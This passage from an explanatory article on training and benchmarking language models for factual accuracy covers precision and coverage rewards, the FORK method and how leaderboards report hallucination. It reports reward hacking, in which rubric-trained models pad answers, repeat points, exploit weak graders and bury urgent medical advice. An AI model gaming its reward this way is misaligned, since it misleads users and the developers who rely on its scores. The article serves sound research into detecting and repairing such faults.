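*Only Say What You Know* offers another comparison. It trained four models with a VeriScore reward based on Chen and colleagues' work and with Chen, Asai and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward. It also tested its own method, in which the model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and then builds the answer from the reliable steps. The scores are F1@K as a percentage, averaged over five sets of questions:

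| Model | Original | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward | Reliability labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Both rewards helped Llama, the model in Chen and colleagues' experiment, far more than they helped the Qwen models, so a developer shouldn't expect the published gains to carry over to a different model. Labelling reliability did better in all four cases, and because F1@K includes coverage, short answers alone can't explain its advantage. But F1@K doesn't measure whether the extra supported claims were relevant, and *Only Say What You Know* doesn't test this separately.

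A simpler alternative is to subtract a fixed amount for each claim. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives an answer 1 − ε for each correct claim and −ε for each incorrect one, as long as the answer follows the required format. Adding a claim then raises the expected reward if its chance of being correct is above ε, however accurate the rest of the answer is. This suits a reader who minds an error ε/(1 − ε) times as much as they value a correct claim. A designer can therefore set ε to 0.5 for a reader who weighs the two equally and to 0.8 for one who minds errors four times as much, whereas a precision score has no such setting. An answer still gains reward for every safe generality, though, so this method needs a separate check for relevance and padding.

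When a model answers from supplied documents, it can also raise its precision by copying them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) finds that training on faithfulness to the documents encourages copying, and that common defences only shift the problem. Copied text is fully supported and can match any length the designer wants, so neither a detail term nor length-matched pairs would discourage copying.

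## Training models on a coverage score

Rewarding coverage removes the incentive to leave things out, but creates an incentive to keep adding text. Developers usually base this reward on a rubric, a list of weighted requirements for each question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models turn reference answers into lists of 7 to 20 requirements. Each requirement was classed as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). During training, a judge model decides which requirements an answer meets, and the reward is the answer's rubric coverage, the weighted share it meets.

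Suppose a question has four requirements, of which two are essential, one is important and one is optional, with a total weight of 3.0. An answer that meets one essential requirement and the optional one scores 0.43. Adding a sentence raises the score to 0.67 if it meets the important requirement and leaves it at 0.43 if it meets none. Adding a sentence therefore raises the expected score if it has any chance of meeting a new requirement, unless it might break another one. Under factual precision, adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim is more likely to be true than the answer's average claim.

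A rubric can also forbid things, but most of the weight usually goes to what an answer should contain. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model to classify nearly 13,000 requirements for 500 questions from *RubricHub* (2026), a large collection of automatically written rubrics. Requirements to include something, such as at least three symptoms, had 90.2% of the weight, while requirements to avoid errors or unwanted content had 8.6%. They point out that listing the facts an answer needs is much easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading, bloated or wrong.

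### What coverage training does to answers

Ryu and colleagues, who propose a repair called FORK, first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small public model, on RubricHub's medical questions with the standard reward. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, graded the answers. Rubric coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, while average length rose from 2,432 to 9,195. They give no unit for length, but it must be characters, because they capped the text at 2,000 tokens. At four or five characters per token, the average answer after training was close to that limit.

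GPT-5.4 also judged whether each sentence was both necessary and factually correct. The share that passed, which the paper calls "precision", fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. "Sentence precision" is a clearer name, because the measure is stricter than factual precision and fails a true sentence if the answer didn't need it. If all sentences are about equally long, the necessary, correct text in the average answer grew from roughly 1,100 characters to 2,300, while the other text grew from roughly 1,300 to 6,900. When GPT-5.4 compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, the trained model won only 3.1% of the time.

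One user asked whether allergies cause coughing and whether there was a medicine for it. The trained model answered, signed off with "Stay well! Qwen", and then started again under a new heading, listing the same three antihistamines four times in total.

Coverage training has a similar effect on questions that mainly test facts. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on rubric coverage alone and tested it on FACTS Grounding, LongFact and FActScore's biographies. Coverage rose from 45.9% to 54.6%, and the average number of factual sentences rose from 16 to 36. The share of answers with no unsupported sentence fell from 21.4% to 9.7%.

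Long answers fail an all-or-nothing check more often, so that fall doesn't mean individual sentences became less reliable. At the original model's error rate per sentence, about 3% of 36-sentence answers would be fully supported, and the trained model did better than that. Wang and colleagues also report that the share of supported claims changed much less during training than coverage or the share of fully supported answers did. A coverage reward can therefore give readers many more errors in total while factual precision stays almost unchanged.

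Extra text can also hide the most important part of an answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it against separate requirements written by doctors, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. Rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, but the score on the doctors' requirements fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one answer, the advice to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters.

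To test what affects the reward, the same study edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model can therefore omit the main recommendation and still score higher by naming one more relevant item.

Rubric rewards sometimes make answers shorter. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), average length fell from 683 tokens to 364 with one set of rubrics and to 425 with rubrics written by people. Because the effect on length varies, developers should measure it.

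### Grader errors and missing requirements

Rubric coverage can rise without the answers getting better, either because the grader credits requirements that an answer hasn't met or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these two causes.

One experiment measured grader errors by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked the requirements that the grader had newly marked as met. With the weak grader, the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer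 met only part of a requirement, left the required statement implied, or merely touched on the topic.

A better grader can't fix a gap in the rubric. Judges who used the rubric preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the stronger grader over the original model's on 85.8% of questions, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. After training, answers had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The trained model met more of the requirements to include something (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the requirements to avoid something (49.6%, down from 51.6%).

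The judges without the rubric also rated the answers on seven-point scales. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. But the correctness score depends on the number of wrong claims, regardless of the answer's length. One or two earn a 5, and three or four earn a 3. As the model met more of the requirements to include something, the number of wrong claims tended to rise, but their share of all claims did not. A benchmark that reported only factual precision and coverage would probably have shown an improvement.

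### How FORK counts unnecessary sentences

FORK adds sentence precision to the reward. It scores each answer in six steps:

1. **Split the answer.** A language model divides it into sentences, drops greetings and headings, and replaces pronouns where a sentence would be unclear alone.
2. **Share out credit.** A grader decides which requirements the answer meets and which sentences contribute to each one. Every met requirement has one point of credit, which its sentences share equally.
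3. **Add up the credit.** A sentence that contributes to several requirements gets credit from each.
4. **Set a threshold.** The grader reads the answer with these totals and chooses the lowest total that makes a sentence necessary.
5. **Check correctness.** The grader judges whether each sentence is true, regardless of whether it is necessary.
6. **Combine the scores.** Sentence precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. The reward is the weighted harmonic mean of this and rubric coverage, the same formula as in ICAT, where a β above 1 gives coverage more weight.

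Suppose a question about an allergic cough has four equally weighted requirements, and an answer consists of these five true sentences:

| Sentence | Requirement | Credit |
|---|---|---:|
| Allergies can cause a cough. | Confirm the link | 1 |
| See a doctor if it lasts more than eight weeks. | Say when to get help | 1/3 |
| A doctor should look at any cough that lasts over eight weeks. | Say when to get help | 1/3 |
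| After eight weeks, make an appointment. | Say when to get help | 1/3 |
| An antihistamine may help. | Name a medicine | 1 |

The answer doesn't mention side effects, the fourth requirement, so its coverage is 0.75. If the grader's threshold is 0.50, only the first and last sentences count as necessary. Sentence precision is then 0.40 and the reward, with β at 1, is 0.52. If the model deletes any two of the three sentences that make the same point about doctors, the remaining one gets full credit, which raises precision to 1.00 and the reward to 0.86.

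With a threshold of 0.25, all five sentences would count as necessary and the reward would already be 0.86, so the repetition would not lower the reward. A low threshold may be justified, though. If the requirement were to name three warning signs and each sentence named a different one, each would also get a third of a point, so credit alone can't distinguish a list from repetition.

The instructions to FORK's grader include a step that is missing from the published formula. After setting the threshold, the grader stops counting a sentence as necessary if it repeats an earlier one, much as Core removes repeated claims. With a threshold of 0.25, this leaves three necessary sentences out of five, for a precision of 0.60 and a reward of 0.67. An implementation based on the formula alone could still count repeated sentences as necessary.

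FORK gives no credit to a sentence that doesn't contribute to any rubric requirement, and treats it as unnecessary. If the rubric omits a dangerous drug interaction, a correct warning about it lowers the reward just as padding would. FORK therefore needs a more complete rubric than the standard reward does.

### Results and simpler alternatives

Ryu and colleagues compared FORK with other ways of discouraging padding, all on the same model and medical questions. Each figure except length is a percentage:

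| Reward | Rubric coverage | Sentence precision | Length | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
| Standard coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1 |
| Two general requirements added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3 |
| More weight on things to avoid | 36.4 | 24.2 | 9,106 | 8.5 |
| New requirements added during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 8,736 | 10.6 |
| Preference over the original model's answer | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4 |
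| Coverage and precision, necessity judged directly | 33.8 | 47.7 | 4,312 | 44.0 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0 |

FORK kept about three quarters of the gain in coverage, with answers less than half as long as those from the standard reward. The paper's abstract gives the standard reward's win rate as 10.6%, but that figure is for the version that added new requirements during training.

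Adding a general rule against padding barely helped. One of the two general requirements was that an answer contain nothing repeated, padded or off topic, and the other was that every claim be correct. Both are all-or-nothing, and they are outnumbered by requirements to include particular content. Once an answer has broken the rule against padding, more padding brings no further penalty. FORK's penalty keeps growing because every unnecessary sentence lowers precision.

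Rewarding the model when its answers were preferred to those of its original version kept answers short, but lost nearly two thirds of the gain in coverage. This reward also closely resembles the win rate used in the final test, so its 65.4% win rate is less surprising than FORK's 68.0%.

The formula also mattered. When Ryu and colleagues replaced the harmonic mean with a simple average, coverage fell to 26.2% and precision rose to 55.3%, because high precision could make up for low coverage. With β set to 1.25, FORK matched the standard reward's coverage (35.8%) with 49.0% precision.

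On science questions, the standard reward did less damage. Answers grew from 2,673 to 4,453 characters and won 38.6% of comparisons with the original model's. With FORK (β = 1.25), answers were 3,038 characters long and won 61.5%. But on ResearchQA, a separate set of research questions, answers covered 58.9% of the rubric with FORK and 64.4% with the standard reward, so someone who wants a broad survey of a field might reasonably choose the standard reward.

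### Changing how requirements add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to scoring each requirement separately and adding up the results, which lets a model make up for one important omission by mentioning several easy points. Its method groups related requirements and gives an answer credit for a group only if it meets every requirement in that group. Grouping the medical requirements without changing their wording raised the score on the doctors' requirements from 26.0 to 34.9. Rewriting each group as a short description with a condition for failure raised it to 36.8, and coverage rose from 32.1 to 35.0.

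Both scores on the doctors' requirements are still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Points from different groups still add up, so extra text can earn more points. Limiting length alone didn't solve the problem either. Answers that were 42% shorter scored only 27.1, so a shorter answer can still cover the wrong things.

A model trained to imitate answers with high rubric scores did much better, scoring 66.3 on the doctors' requirements. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* took these answers from RubricHub, which had kept the best of six for each question. Using a rubric to choose answers for a model to imitate may therefore do less harm than training the model to keep raising its rubric score, though the quality of the original answers probably matters too.

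For factual questions, it makes sense to combine rubric coverage with a check on whether claims are supported. Wang and colleagues tried a reward with half its weight on whether every sentence was supported, 40% on coverage and 10% on whether a judge preferred the answer to the original model's. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences |
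|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Support, detail and preference | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 |
| Support, coverage and preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |

The third row uses a reward adapted from Chen and colleagues' reward for precision, detail and relevance. This reward increased the number of factual sentences but lowered coverage, which supports the objection that counting supported claims doesn't show whether an answer includes the claims a reader needs. Replacing the detail term with rubric coverage improved both support and coverage over the original model. The same replacement worked better still on an 8-billion-parameter model, where fully supported answers rose from 20.6% to 38.2% and coverage from 36.4% to 46.1%, with slightly fewer factual sentences.

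A simpler fix is to vary which requirements count at each training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly ignored 30% or 50% of them, so that a model couldn't rely on the same easy requirements every time. On science questions, a stronger judge's score late in training was 57.4 with half the requirements ignored, compared with 50.4 with the full rubric. The score had still fallen 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. Dropping requirements at random makes shortcuts less reliable, but it doesn't penalize unnecessary text.

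Developers can also reward brevity directly. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gave a bonus for shortness only to answers that scored above average for their question. This cut the length of Qwen3-4B's output by about a third while keeping all the average gain in quality. The quality score came from a model of human preferences. If it came from rubric coverage instead, the bonus would favour the shorter of two high-coverage answers, but it wouldn't show whether either had left out something important.

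### How much depends on the judges

All these experiments use language models to judge the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel agreed fairly well with medical and science experts on whether answers met individual requirements. This doesn't show that the experts and the panel would prefer the same answers overall.

The win rates depend heavily on the judges' instructions. Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues, under which judges score conciseness and rank a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. These instructions are sensible, but they make a low win rate for padded answers more likely. With different instructions, FORK's win rate rose from 68.0% to 84.8%, while the version that judged necessity directly rose from 44.0% to 84.6%, nearly eliminating FORK's 24-point lead. Ryu and colleagues left the standard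 reward out of this second comparison, so we can't tell how much of that reward's 3.1% win rate was due to the instructions.

Judges also disagree. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges given no rubric both preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 65.7% of decided comparisons and the other in 93.6%. On science questions, one preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of cases and the other in 90.3%. The evidence that coverage training makes answers worse is therefore much stronger for medicine than for science.

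Judging which sentences in an answer are necessary is particularly difficult. On 40 answers, the grader that Ryu and colleagues chose for training had a correlation of only 0.53 with the majority judgment of three leading models on necessity, compared with 0.70 on factual correctness. FORK calculates credits during training without directly asking whether a sentence is necessary. But the reported sentence precision comes from asking GPT-5.4 that question directly, so small differences in precision mean little.

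A deletion test gives better evidence for the credits. Ryu and colleagues removed sentences from 40 answers, starting with the sentences FORK rated unnecessary, and coverage barely fell until about 40% of the sentences were gone. When they chose which sentences to remove by direct judgements of necessity instead, coverage fell gradually from the start. This shows that FORK can find sentences that add little to rubric coverage, though a reader might still have wanted some of them.

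The models in these experiments were also small, mostly between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-grader experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share of wrongly credited requirements rose by about as much as it had for the smaller models. Those runs tested whether larger models exploit grader errors, but not whether they also pad their answers when the grader is accurate and the rubric is incomplete.

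## Testing a benchmark for length exploits

A designer can use the five steps below to find most of these problems in a few days, before anyone trains a model on the score. Anyone deciding whether to trust a published benchmark can follow them too, if the scoring program is public.

### Decide what the reader needs

Whether a score favours short answers too much or too little depends on what the reader wants. Someone who asks for a boiling point wants a brief reply. A lecturer preparing a class wants a full account and will accept a few mistakes. A hospital writing a leaflet may want no errors, even if that means leaving things out.

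For brief replies, the designer can write the shortest sufficient answer and measure how much longer each reply is. For the other two, the designer must choose *c*, the harm of an unsupported claim relative to the value of a supported one. If the lecturer's *c* is 1 and the hospital's is 10, the lecturer and the hospital need opposite rankings of the invented biographies A, B and C.

Before computing any scores, the designer should show intended readers about twenty pairs of real answers and ask which answer in each pair they prefer. If the benchmark's scores reverse many of these preferences, its formula is wrong for those readers. The simplest fix is to give one point for each supported claim and subtract *c* points for each unsupported one. A benchmark meant for both the lecturer and the hospital needs a separate ranking for each.

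### Score deliberately bad answers

Next, the designer writes deliberately bad answers and scores them alongside honest ones. Jiang and colleagues trained models to write such answers when they tested Core, but a person can write them by hand. Cheng and colleagues give examples that would work for questions about a document. One, answering a request for the main causes of the Great Depression, calls it a difficult time with many causes and effects.

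These are invented counts for a biography of Ada Novak, the chemist from the earlier examples. Coverage is the share of her ten listed facts that the answer contains:

| Answer | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | F1@24 | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest biography | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| One safe sentence | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
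| One fact in 30 wordings | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 30 obvious truths | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| True article about water filters in general | 60 | 57 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Long list of guesses | 120 | 36 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.80 |

A bad answer that beats the honest one reveals a fault. Here four of them beat it on precision and three on F1@24, while only the guesses beat it on coverage. Each has its own repair:

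| Bad answer that wins | Repair |
|---|---|
| One safe sentence | Add a coverage term or an eligibility check |
| Refusal | Stop dropping refusals from the average, or publish the refusal rate beside the score |
| One fact repeated | Remove overlapping claims before counting |
| Obvious truths | Filter out obvious claims, or use a list of expected facts |
| Irrelevant article | Give no credit for claims that don't bear on the request |
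| Long list of guesses | Subtract points for unsupported claims |

A benchmark should be tested on two kinds of refusal. It should score a refusal to describe a famous person below an honest biography, and a refusal to describe a person who doesn't exist above a made-up biography.

Counting the claims by hand before running the program helps locate the source of an error. If the formula scores the bad answer higher even with the hand counts, the problem is in the formula. If the bad answer scores higher only when the program runs, the problem is in the splitter or the judge. Judges make many mistakes. In the image questions of Google's FACTS suite, for example, human annotators confirmed only 63% of the contradictions that the automatic judge reported.

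The designer should retest every bad answer after each fix to the benchmark, because a fix can create a new weakness. OpenAI scores answers to HealthBench, its set of health conversations, against rubrics and adjusts the scores for length. On the hardest version, an answer loses 3.92 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains as much for every 500 below. Unless the full formula sets a limit, an empty answer that earned no rubric points would score 15.7, compared with 20.2 for GPT-5.3 Instant.

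### Ask for several lengths

In the third step, the same model answers the same requests at several lengths, and the designer plots the score against the length of what it actually wrote. One of the lengths should be whatever the model writes without instructions. These are invented averages:

| Words | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | F1@24 | F1@64 | Value to a reader with *c* = 1 |
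|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 9 |
| 200 | 18 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 16 |
| 400 | 32 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 24 |
| 800 | 50 | 30 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 20 |

A score is faulty if it peaks at the wrong length. A 400-word answer is best for this reader, but precision is highest at 100 words and F1@64 at 800. A score can fall as answers get longer without being faulty, since the last 400 words here contain more errors than facts. If the peak comes too early, the score needs a coverage term, or more weight on the one it has. If it comes too late, the designer can lower K or penalise each unsupported claim. A sudden jump in the score usually means that the formula contains a threshold, like the ten-claim rule in the FActScore program, and developers will aim for the length just past it.

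Before changing the formula, someone should manually review a sample of the claims that the checker rejected in the longest answers. If many of those claims are true, the checker needs better evidence.

OpenAI ran a version of this test to set the length adjustment for HealthBench, using several of its models at different verbosity settings. The penalty for 500 extra characters ranges from 0.20 points on one version of the benchmark to 3.92 on another. Because the penalty varies this much even between versions that share a general method, a designer shouldn't borrow a length correction from a similar benchmark.

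### Change the target and the weights

The fourth step needs no new answers. The designer picks the lowest and highest values of K they could defend to a sceptical reader, recomputes the scores at several values in between, and checks whether the ranking changes, as it did for A, B and C.

If a score combines precision with coverage, β, the weight on coverage, needs the same testing. With β at 1, Novak's honest biography beats the list of guesses by 0.69 to 0.44. At 2, its lead shrinks to 0.63 against 0.60, and at 3 the guesses win by 0.69 to 0.62. TREC once used 3 with its length allowance, so a value can be a bad choice here even if an established evaluation has used it.

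If two models swap ranks as K varies within the defensible range, the benchmark hasn't shown which is better. The designer can publish both rankings, or go back to the readers from the first step and narrow the range. Choosing the K that gives the most plausible winner would let the designer's expectations decide the ranking. When some questions call for much longer answers than others, a separate target for each question may settle the ranking better than any single K.

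### Compare score gains with preferences

The last step checks for faults that nobody thought to test for. The designer takes two versions of a model, one of which scores clearly higher, and asks people which version's answers they prefer. The designer should hide the scores and the rubric from them and randomize the order of the answers. A language model can replace the people if it wasn't used in the scoring, but the designer should run it with at least two sets of instructions, because a model told to value brevity will find more padding than one that isn't.

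If scores rise while people's preference for the answers falls, that is a sign of a fault in the benchmark, as it was when Chen and colleagues rewarded precision and detail together. Grouping the comparisons by whether the higher-scoring answer was longer, shorter or about the same length helps to find the cause. If people reject the higher-scoring answer mainly when it is longer, the likely cause is padding. If they reject it mainly when it is shorter, the score probably ignores omissions. Reading twenty or thirty of the rejected answers should confirm the cause and show which repair in the table to use.

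With 200 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so a preference of 54% shows very little. A preference test can show that a score rewards useless text, but it can't replace the fact check because people also like some wrong answers.

### What to publish

A benchmark that passes these tests can still mislead if it publishes one number. This table shows a better format, with **invented results** for three models. Claims and words are averages per answered request, and the F1@K scores assume that every answer has the average number of claims:

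| Model | Refused | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Coverage | Words | F1@16 | F1@32 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| X | 3% | 18 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 150 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Y | 1% | 30 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 380 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Z | 35% | 16 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 130 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

Z has the highest precision and F1@16, but it refuses a third of the requests. Precision alone doesn't show which model is best, because that depends on *c*. Over 100 requests, X gives about 1,750 supported claims and 190 unsupported ones, while Z gives 1,040 and 65, so Z is better than X only for someone whose *c* is above about 5.5. Y gives about 2,970 supported claims and 990 unsupported ones, so it is better than X for anyone whose *c* is below about 1.5.

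The designer should also publish the number of requests, the margins of error, the claim splitter, the source of evidence and the version of the judge. Counts for each answer are better than averages, which can hide that a model writes nothing for some requests and far too much for others. If the benchmark removes repeated or obvious claims, the table should give the counts before and after.

### Reporting a curve

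Most models can write more or less cautiously, so even a full row of numbers describes only one of the ways a model can behave. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the user specify a level of factuality, such as 80%, with each question. The model should then give as much information as it can while keeping at least that share of its claims correct.

To train a model for this, they needed answers to the same question at different levels. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct write an ordinary biography and GPT-4 split it into claims. Mistral then classified each claim as true or false, and they used the probability it assigned to "True" as its confidence in the claim. They removed the claims with the lowest confidence one at a time until the rest reached the required level, and GPT-4 merged those into a new biography. Doing this for ten levels, from 10% to 100%,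 gave 3,302 training examples about 450 people.

The test used FActScore and a separate set of 183 people. These are the percentages of biographies that reached each level:

| Method | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary request | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Level stated in the request, no training | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Level stated in the request, after training | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

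Stating the level did not help the untrained model. Training helped most at the strictest level, where about 43 biographies were fully correct instead of none. At 80%, the gain was about five biographies, which could easily be chance.

The trained model still missed the requested level more than three quarters of the time. It succeeded more often when asked for 100% than for 80%. Every fully correct biography also meets the 80% level, so a user who wanted 80% would have had a better chance by asking for 100%. The model had learned to be more careful on request, but the requested percentage was a poor predictor of the result. The published results cover only one small model, so larger ones may follow such requests more closely.

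Gong and colleagues then plotted factuality against informativeness, with one point for each requested level. A better model's curve lies further towards high values of both. The trained model's curve was generally slightly better than the untrained model's, most clearly at high factuality.

A plot like this shows more than a single score, but the choice of axes matters. Gong and colleagues measure informativeness as the number of all claims in the answer, true or false. If an answer has 40 claims, 32 of them supported, adding 40 invented claims doubles its informativeness but lowers its factuality from 0.80 to 0.40. Adding 40 obvious truths instead also doubles its informativeness, and raises its factuality to 0.90. Padding with obvious truths therefore distorts comparisons everywhere on the plot, while invented claims do little harm to comparisons at the same factuality, because the model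 with more claims then also has more supported ones.

The paper's introduction describes a different measure, the number of validated claims relative to the length of the answer. This would remove the credit for invented claims, but an answer with a single short fact could score very well.

Plotting supported claims against unsupported ones, after removing padding, would be more useful. In the invented test of four lengths, going from 100 to 200 words adds 8.5 supported claims and 1.5 unsupported ones, which is worthwhile if *c* is below about 5.7. Going from 200 to 400 words is worthwhile if *c* is below about 2.3, and from 400 to 800 if it is below about 0.8. Readers can find the best point on the curve for their own *c*, so the designer doesn't have to choose one value for everybody. However, every model has to be run several times instead of once, and if two models' curves cross, a leaderboard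 has no single winner.

### What leaderboards and AI companies report

Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from documents, runs a leaderboard for hallucinations in summaries. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles. A detection model judges each summary, and the hallucination rate is the share that fail. Vectara also reports the answer rate and the average summary length in words. It leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and warns that a model could lower its rate by refusing difficult articles. Its chart of the top 25 models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time.

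The answer rate can greatly change how models compare. In the August 2025 table for Vectara's older set of articles, copied on Ecosyste.ms, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a hallucination rate of 0.7% and Kimi K2 had 1.1%. But Gemini answered every time and Kimi only 89.5% of the time, so Gemini summarized 99.3% of the articles without hallucinating and Kimi 88.5%.

Average summary length is less informative than answer rate, and neither figure shows whether a summary includes the main points. Vectara's instructions limit a summary to 20% of the article's length but set no minimum, so a one-sentence summary of a long legal document would count as answered and free of hallucination if it were vague but true. Brevity doesn't explain why the leading model ranked first in the older table, though, because its summaries averaged 86.9 words while those of several close rivals averaged 61 to 80.

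OpenAI's practice varies from one document to the next. The chart of production traffic in its GPT-5 system card of August 2025 gives correct claims per response beside the error rates. gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 made 7.7, but only 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% of o3's. By those averages, the newer model made half a correct claim fewer per response and about 0.8 fewer incorrect ones, which is an improvement for anyone whose *c* is above about 0.6.

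The August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 describes two measures of hallucination, the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses conversations in which users had flagged a mistake, and measures how often a response contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. A model can lower the rate of responses with any error just by writing less, as with the grounding check in FACTS. Astra may well be more accurate than its predecessor, but its card's two measures can't show how much of the improvement comes from saying less.

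The same card accounts for length much better in its health results, where it gives the adjusted score, the raw score and the average length in characters. On the main HealthBench test, GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, had a higher raw score than Astra (58.7 to 56.9), but its answers were also longer, averaging 2,285 characters to Astra's 1,760. After the adjustment, Astra led 58.3 to 57.0. Because the card gives both scores, readers who doubt the adjustment can see that it changes the ranking. OpenAI could publish its hallucination results in the same form.

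The announcement of Astra shows why the basic details matter too. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the hallucination rate on the launch page went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version and set-up. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the variation can be as large as half the published rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card didn't even give the number of test items.

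The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the equivalent trade-off for short questions. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 when it had to rely on memory, and it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Its net accuracy was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Reporting these results together is more informative than reporting only an error rate, because it separates a change in knowledge from a change in willingness to guess.

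*Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, but fifteenth on a measure of how often models give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

Google's FACTS suite (Cheng et al.) separates coverage from errors in its questions about images. An answer counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.9% and GPT-5 scored 44.1%, which is within the margins of error. But Gemini covered the essential facts more often (67.7% against 59.9%), and GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often (64.7% against 58.8%). Those two figures are much more useful for choosing between the models than their nearly equal accuracy scores. For questions about long documents, where answers are longer and length matters more, FACTS reports one accuracy figure per model.
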